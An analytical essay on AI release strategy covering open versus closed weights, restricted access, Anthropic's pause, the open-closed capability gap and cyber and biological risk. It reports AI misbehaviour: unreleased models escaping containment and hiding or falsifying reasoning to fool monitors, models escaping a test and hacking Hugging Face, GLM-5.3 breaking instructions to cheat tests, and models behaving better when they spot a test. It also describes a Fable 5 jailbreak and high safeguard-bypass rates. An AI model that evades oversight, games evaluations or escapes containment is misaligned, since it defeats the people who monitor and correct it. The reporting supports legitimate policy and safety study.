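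Even if the releases did move the market, we can't tell why from Björkegren's results. Investors may have expected open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Björkegren also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that open models encourage many companies to borrow money to build their own AI systems, and the extra borrowing raises interest rates.

Share prices could help a developer decide whether to publish. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. In the full sample, the difference was slightly reversed for Google and Amazon, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The estimates also combine each company's own releases with its competitors', so they can't show whether investors punished Meta for giving Llama away.

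## Restricted release and internal use of the strongest models

Meta kept the weights of Muse Wonder private but let outside developers pay to use the model. Other companies have restricted access further, offering their strongest model only to selected organisations or reserving it for their own staff. In Teece's terms, such a developer integrates, meaning it uses the invention itself instead of licensing it.

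### When a model is worth more unsold

A developer can use a strong model to write code, run experiments and cut its costs. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic produced 80 per cent of its code with its coding tool, Claude Code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut the company's cost of serving customers by 20 per cent. That saving would have been worth $640 million on the estimated $3.2 billion OpenAI spent running its models during GPT-5's four months as flagship.

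Faster research may be worth even more. Suppose a new model speeds up research by 25 per cent, so that its successor takes eight months to develop instead of ten. If rivals don't speed up too, the successor's lead grows by two months. In the earlier pricing example, each extra month of lead was worth $300 million, so the gain would be $600 million.

A developer can use a model internally while selling it, as OpenAI does with Sol, so withholding it makes commercial sense only if selling it widely would do the business more harm than good. Rivals' engineers might use the model to speed up their own research, which would cancel the lead the developer gains from using it, or they might distil it by training their own models on its outputs. Customers' requests also take up chips that the developer's researchers could use, and misuse can bring lawsuits or trouble with the government.

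How much a developer loses by delaying release depends on when rivals can start to catch up. The model in the earlier example brought in $3 billion over a year, at $400 million a month for the six months it led and $100 million a month afterwards. If the developer keeps it in-house for the first three months, and rivals working independently still catch up in month six, it earns $1.8 billion that year. If rivals can't begin until they can query the model, the six-month lead starts at launch and the developer earns $2.7 billion. The evidence on distillation suggests that real rivals are closer to the first case, so private use would have to bring in a great deal to justify the delay.

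Using a model internally also requires the right complementary assets. An AI company has the chips and researchers to use a model for AI research, but if the model is good at finding flaws in software, the company needs the people who maintain that software to fix the flaws. In that case, sharing the model with selected partners can be more useful than only using it internally.

Both arrangements make copying harder. A rival can't collect answers from a model it can't query, and a developer can watch a hundred named partners more closely than millions of accounts. Claw Times reports that from June 2026 OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models to log in with a phishing-resistant method. A developer that sells a model to everyone needs other defences. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* says Fable 5 came with a classifier, a program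 that screens the model's traffic, to detect large-scale distillation.

### Staged release and vetted users

Developers were restricting models before there was much of a market for them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It let several university groups study the risks while it released larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two recent computer science graduates had published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, so the restriction delayed others by about six months.

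Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the risk it posed to computer security. The model could find thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human help, according to Claw Times. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* dates the model's strictly limited release to early April 2026. Only a handful of organisations had access at first because Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

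On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 versions. When a request to Fable 5 about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity triggers one of its classifiers, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that it had made the safeguards broad so it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

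OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Machine Herald (2026) places at the top of three levels of access. The public gets the standard model, vetted defenders get one with looser filters, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber to test in controlled settings whether attackers could exploit a flaw. Even that version refuses to steal passwords or deploy malicious software. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's decision to limit its own most permissive cybersecurity model to chosen partners weakens that criticism.

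### The government shutdown of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

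According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about it. Anthropic described the method as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

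Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic (2026) later reported that at least eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence.

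On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected defenders. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, although it considered the work involved routine defence.

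Political hostility may have played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But officials intervened with OpenAI as well. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners and told officials which partners were taking part. It released the model generally on 9 July.

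The White House maintained that it had no such power over releases. An executive order of 2 June bars any mandatory federal licence or clearance for releasing a model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes an official saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The Fable directive shows that export controls can have much the same effect as a mandatory licence, though they worked in that case only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

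The episode exposed a commercial weakness of paid access. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales to general users while it was preparing to go public, and the threat of another shutdown could have put off investors. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Customers outside the United States now have another reason to prefer models they can run themselves.

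### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out proposals for AI legislation and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. Its measures affect different stages of a model's life:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values).
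- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

Discussing misuse, Amodei acknowledged that the existing classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said no security incident had prompted the training delay.

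Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a pause in AI research, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so a later training run can use better methods. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the delay's effect.

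The 14-day wait could matter more, because it limits the use of a new model to build its successor. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a rapid acceleration of AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a simulation of technology that doesn't exist yet.

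### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

A developer can give the same safety reason for restricting a model whether or not it also expects to profit, so outsiders have to look at how the developer acts. They can ask whether it also limits its own use of the model, whether it gives up revenue, and whether anyone independent can verify the danger it claims.

| Restriction | Did the developer limit its own use? | Did it give up revenue? | Could outsiders check the danger? |
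|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | Hardly any, since OpenAI had no product based on it | Partly, through university partners |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It announced no such limit | Probably some | Partly, but Anthropic chose who had access |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, 2026 | It announced no such limit | Probably little, since the standard model stayed on sale | Partly, but OpenAI chose who had access |
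| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | Yes, for one model and for some research | Probably some, from later launches | Partly, through evaluators working inside the company |

Whether a developer limits its own use of a model matters only for some dangers. A developer that fears misuse by criminals can reasonably let trusted employees keep using the model, but keeping it inside the company does not solve the problem of a model acting against instructions or of someone stealing its weights. OpenAI's continued use of GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of its motive, because the danger it described was misuse by the public. Anthropic's November measures are stronger evidence, because the company cited concerns about alignment and security and also restricted its own staff.

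Lost revenue is an imperfect sign that a restriction is sincere, because a reputation for safety can bring in money later. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but also that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He wants this kind of competitive pressure to push other companies to adopt similar practices. A costly restriction may therefore be both sincere and good for business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges Anthropic's record mixed, since the company sometimes accepts a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

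*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors may have thought that better safeguards would prevent another shutdown, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in code-breaking. A one-day movement in a newly listed share can't show what the delay will cost. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so it could afford to wait.

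Anthropic's decision to reassign staff is harder to explain as publicity, because those people could have been improving products. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators with access to the original schedule could answer the question directly, but outsiders have only Amodei's word that training would otherwise have started in November.

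As with Meta's Muse Wonder, the timing of a later release can also help show why the developer restricted the model. Anthropic opened a version of Mythos to the public about two months after the first restricted release, once it had built safeguards. This is consistent with a real concern about misuse, but a company eager for revenue would also have built them quickly. If Anthropic ends the November pause soon after a rival launches a better model, without showing that its classifiers have improved, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

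### Models that the public never sees

When a company withholds a model, the public may not learn what it can do or how safely the company uses it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

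The sources said that the most advanced models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so it is hard to know how widespread these problems are.

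Public events support part of the account. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were responsible for hacking the hosting site Hugging Face. A model can therefore harm people outside the company before the company decides to sell it.

Internal use may also speed up AI progress, since developers use their strongest models to build the next ones. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international tools for slowing progress, because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. A developer that gives up internal use for a few months can fall behind in research as well as lose sales, since its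 rivals can keep using their own models.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with the critics on one point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, Amodei's essay proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block the training or use if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

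## How release choices affect the spread of dangerous capabilities

The US government could force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, but no order could have withdrawn a model whose weights had already been published. Much of the risk therefore depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, and on what defenders do before then.

### What changes when the weights are public

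A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, ban accounts and fix problems, but it gives up these safeguards when it publishes the weights. If the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the published version will refuse them too, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

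The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Baptista and Chen, its protections included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect a copy of the model only if its operator chooses to use them. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards. In simulated attacks, simple methods got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

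Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no hosting company, including Z.ai, blocked their attacks on a web browser. They had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise it looked just like a real attack.

Closed access has weaknesses too. Insiders or hackers may steal the weights, rivals can copy some of a model's skills through distillation, and criminals can misuse a hosted model until the developer notices. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe mentions Anthropic's reports of such misuse, including one on an espionage campaign in which AI did much of the hacking. He still considers an open model run privately the greater danger.

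Anthropic could report those cases because it can see its customers' traffic. Nobody can similarly see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so a count of known incidents would probably make these models look safer than they are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the open-closed gap as the time since the best closed model was only as good as today's best open-weight one. Epoch AI and AISI have both measured it more than once. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has matched individual open-weight models to older closed ones.

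Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months between open and closed models on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3's hacking ability level with that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models covered | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
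| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the October 2025 figure, Epoch AI tracked the best score of any model and the best score of any open-weight model over time, then measured the average lag between them. The lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126 and counted as level, about 14 months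 after GPT-4. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each date from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months with the same models and test results.

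AISI tested hacking skills directly by giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could do to what requires an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall by losing track of a long task.

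### Why the measurements differ

Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary partly because they define catching up differently, and more of the variation comes from the dates they use. An open model is closest to the frontier when it comes out, so a comparison made then gives the smallest gap. The gap then grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. If open models came out every three months, each four months behind on its first day, the gap would average about five and a half months.

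Whether open models lag further behind in hacking or in general ability seems to depend on the model and the tests. In Epoch AI's figures, open models appear to lag further in hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall but Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

Closed models also don't improve at a steady rate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure, based on comparisons with earlier models, could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which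 are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

Test scores can make open models look better or worse than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests, which would make the measured gap with closed models too small. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, so a correct answer did not always demonstrate the skill being tested. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

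The true gap is also larger than the one measured between public models, because the comparison often leaves out the best closed models. Companies hold some models back, and Epoch AI can score only those with enough public test results. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners about two months before it released Fable 5 to the public, and employees have described even stronger models inside the leading companies.

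A gap measured in months doesn't account for price. At list prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot launched it as a paid service but before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and with the strongest closed American models.

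The first test was ExploitBench and the second was "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for each stage toward a working exploit. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
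| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws taken to the final stage, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore clearly better than the previous open-weight leader but clearly worse than the frontier models. It still completed one full attack, and the two institutes concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended and vulnerable company network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Before K3, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed the exercise.

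K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. For an attacker without special access, the practical difference between K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the difference in their test scores.

The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They also estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. On their overall scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real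 one. It had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

### What is known about biology

For biological weapons, the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from tests of particular models. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Even these versions performed worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had already judged to be below its "high" danger threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance it.

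OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish. The experiment is more informative than an ordinary safety test because it assumes the safeguards will fail. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the results are reassuring only about models of similar strength. On Epoch AI's general index, the larger gpt-oss model scored about 141, o3 about 147, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, about 152. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological risk, but the 2025 result can't show that later open models are safe.

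A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from their training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. This left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and no measured loss of ability elsewhere. The safeguard also withstood later training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had. The models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

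Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models, and a model that large might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Some dangerous biological knowledge is specialised enough to remove, but attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing it, which developers want their models to do well.

### Why one company's restraint only buys time

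Developers behind the frontier usually have the least to lose by publishing their models, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. In the earlier example, the lagging developer that sold only models could earn $240 million from paid access or $300 million from open release. Suppose open release also causes $1 billion of expected harm to strangers. Because open release earns the developer $60 million more, it will still choose it if it expects to bear less than 6 per cent of the harm through lawsuits, fines or damage to its reputation. The example leaves out the benefit to honest users, which might exceed the harm if the model were less dangerous.

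Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more developers. If five companies can each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse, because the group member most willing to act decides the outcome for everyone.

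In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting one company's model could no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. This was slightly premature, because the best open-weight model at the time matched closed models from February but not Mythos Preview. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had largely caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, so Anthropic's restraint had given defenders an extra four to five months.

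### What several months are worth to defenders

Defenders can use a delay in a model's release to find and fix old flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or about 30 a month. At that rate, Mozilla would have fixed only about 135 bugs during a delay of four and a half months, so the delay was valuable mainly because Mozilla had the stronger model while most attackers did not. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to better techniques for directing the models.

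Other organisations in Anthropic's restricted programme also benefited. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox is open-source software, so the public can often read a fix before Mozilla sends it to users, and a skilled attacker may be able to tell from the fix what was wrong. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval, called the patch gap, using only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

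Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly on preliminary experiments and a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay protected Firefox users. Firefox now issues an update every week. An attacker who started on the day of an update and needed the full 48 hours would have about five days left before the next one. After the initial preparation, keeping up with every update for a year would cost about $52,000, which many criminal groups could afford. At today's pace, attackers would have had about 20 such opportunities in the roughly 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and the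 delay spared Firefox users from these cheap attacks. The estimate assumes that GLM-5.3 would have worked equally well on earlier versions of Firefox and that somebody would have used it.

Repairing an old flaw during the delay has a permanent benefit. Attackers also miss the 20 opportunities during the delay, but once the open model arrives, they can try again with every new update. The delay protects people from those attacks in the long run only if software makers use it to change how they work. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can send them out, and to release them faster.

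Even a well-prepared defender remains exposed. Months after Mozilla's burst of repairs, all the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a hospital or factory may take months to replace vulnerable software.

### Does openness favour defenders?

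The July 2026 letter in support of open weights claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers and makes safeguards easier to develop. The letter's supporters got a good example that month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one such attack can fend off millions more.

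The attack came from a closed developer's models and an open model helped to stop it, which weakens the case that keeping a model closed is enough. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and independent researchers also revealed cases of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems.

But most targets of cybercrime, unlike Hugging Face, don't employ AI engineers who know how to run and direct a large model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called Delangue's claim overstated. He argued that attackers adapt faster because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

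Mozilla's experience supports the letter's claim that advanced AI can help defenders, but not its claim that open release does. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", but it reached that view with a closed model that most attackers could not use. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai replied that a restricted programme leaves out small security teams and open-source developers. That is a real drawback, because much of the software that large companies rely on comes from small volunteer projects. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in code.

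In software, the balance between attackers and defenders depends heavily on who gets a model first and how quickly they can send out repairs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks defence may be much harder in biology. In his July reply to the letter on Anthropic's website, he wrote that sufficiently capable models might help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight.

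Amodei presented this as a worry to test, and wrote that broad access was "at least as likely" to favour attackers as defenders. An attacker would still need laboratory skill, which a model can only partly supply. But if he is right about the asymmetry between attackers and defenders, a five-month delay would help far less against a biological threat than it helped Mozilla.

### Mandatory testing and delayed release

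Amodei argues that banning Chinese open-weight models in American businesses would do little to prevent attacks, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan them. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups. These mandatory tests would then show whether open models are more dangerous. American practice fell short of this in the summer of 2026. According to The Next Web, a new voluntary White House framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones.

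Testing can prevent the release of dangerous weights only if it finishes before the release and someone can act on the result. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai had published the model. The joint report on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, but neither government had the power to stop the release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, after the weights were public. These reports could still warn defenders.

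A test result that justifies releasing a closed model may not justify releasing an open one. A closed model can reasonably be tested with its filters running, because the developer can keep them running and repair them. An open model should pass without its safeguards, and after the kind of hostile retraining that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. Regulators would also have to choose what to compare a new model with. If they check only whether it is much more dangerous than models already available, a series of slightly more dangerous models could each pass and still add up to a large increase in danger.

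Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the most capable hacking models.

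A two-week delay covers about two Firefox updates, but Mozilla needed a month to make its 423 repairs. Delaying publication by three or four months would give defenders much more time. It need not cost the developer much, because it could sell access in the meantime. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, though apparently for commercial reasons. The developer would still risk losing attention and customers to a rival that published first, so a voluntary delay would probably be short unless other developers agreed to it too.

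Delaying release works where defenders can use the time to make repairs, as they can with much software. It does little about a biological capability that would take years to defend against, so developers would have to keep any model that fails the test for that capability closed, or prevent models from learning the dangerous material. Amodei also mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may make open-weight models safer.

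Neither remedy works in one country alone, because anyone can download a model published in another. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too.

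## How release choices affect outside scrutiny

Governments that want dangerous models tested before release need testers who can see enough to judge them. But developers have commercial reasons to limit what testers see. Much of the evidence about a model's safety, such as how the company trained it and what went wrong, would also help a rival build a model.

A sceptic can't judge a developer's claim that its model is safe without seeing the evidence, but if the developer publishes the evidence, its competitors get it for free. This resembles Arrow's information paradox. Publishing the weights avoids part of the problem by letting anyone test the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can show the evidence to evaluators who agree to keep it confidential.

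### What outsiders can check

Each level of access in the table lets outsiders investigate a safety question that they could not settle with the level before it.

| Access | A question it lets outsiders investigate |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Which dangers does the developer claim to have tested for? |
| Queries | Does the model really refuse harmful requests, however people phrase them? |
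| Visible reasoning | Did the model refuse because it suspected a test? |
| Weights | How dangerous would the model be if someone trained it to stop refusing? |
| Staff and training records | Did training reward deception, and did the model cause trouble inside the company before release? |

A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and its answers alone won't show why. Visible reasoning can help show the cause, but it is imperfect evidence because what a model writes down may not match what drives its behaviour.

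Researchers who have a model's weights can retrain it, study its internal workings and give another team exactly the same version to test. A hosted model may change or disappear before anyone can repeat a study. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also warned that people who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

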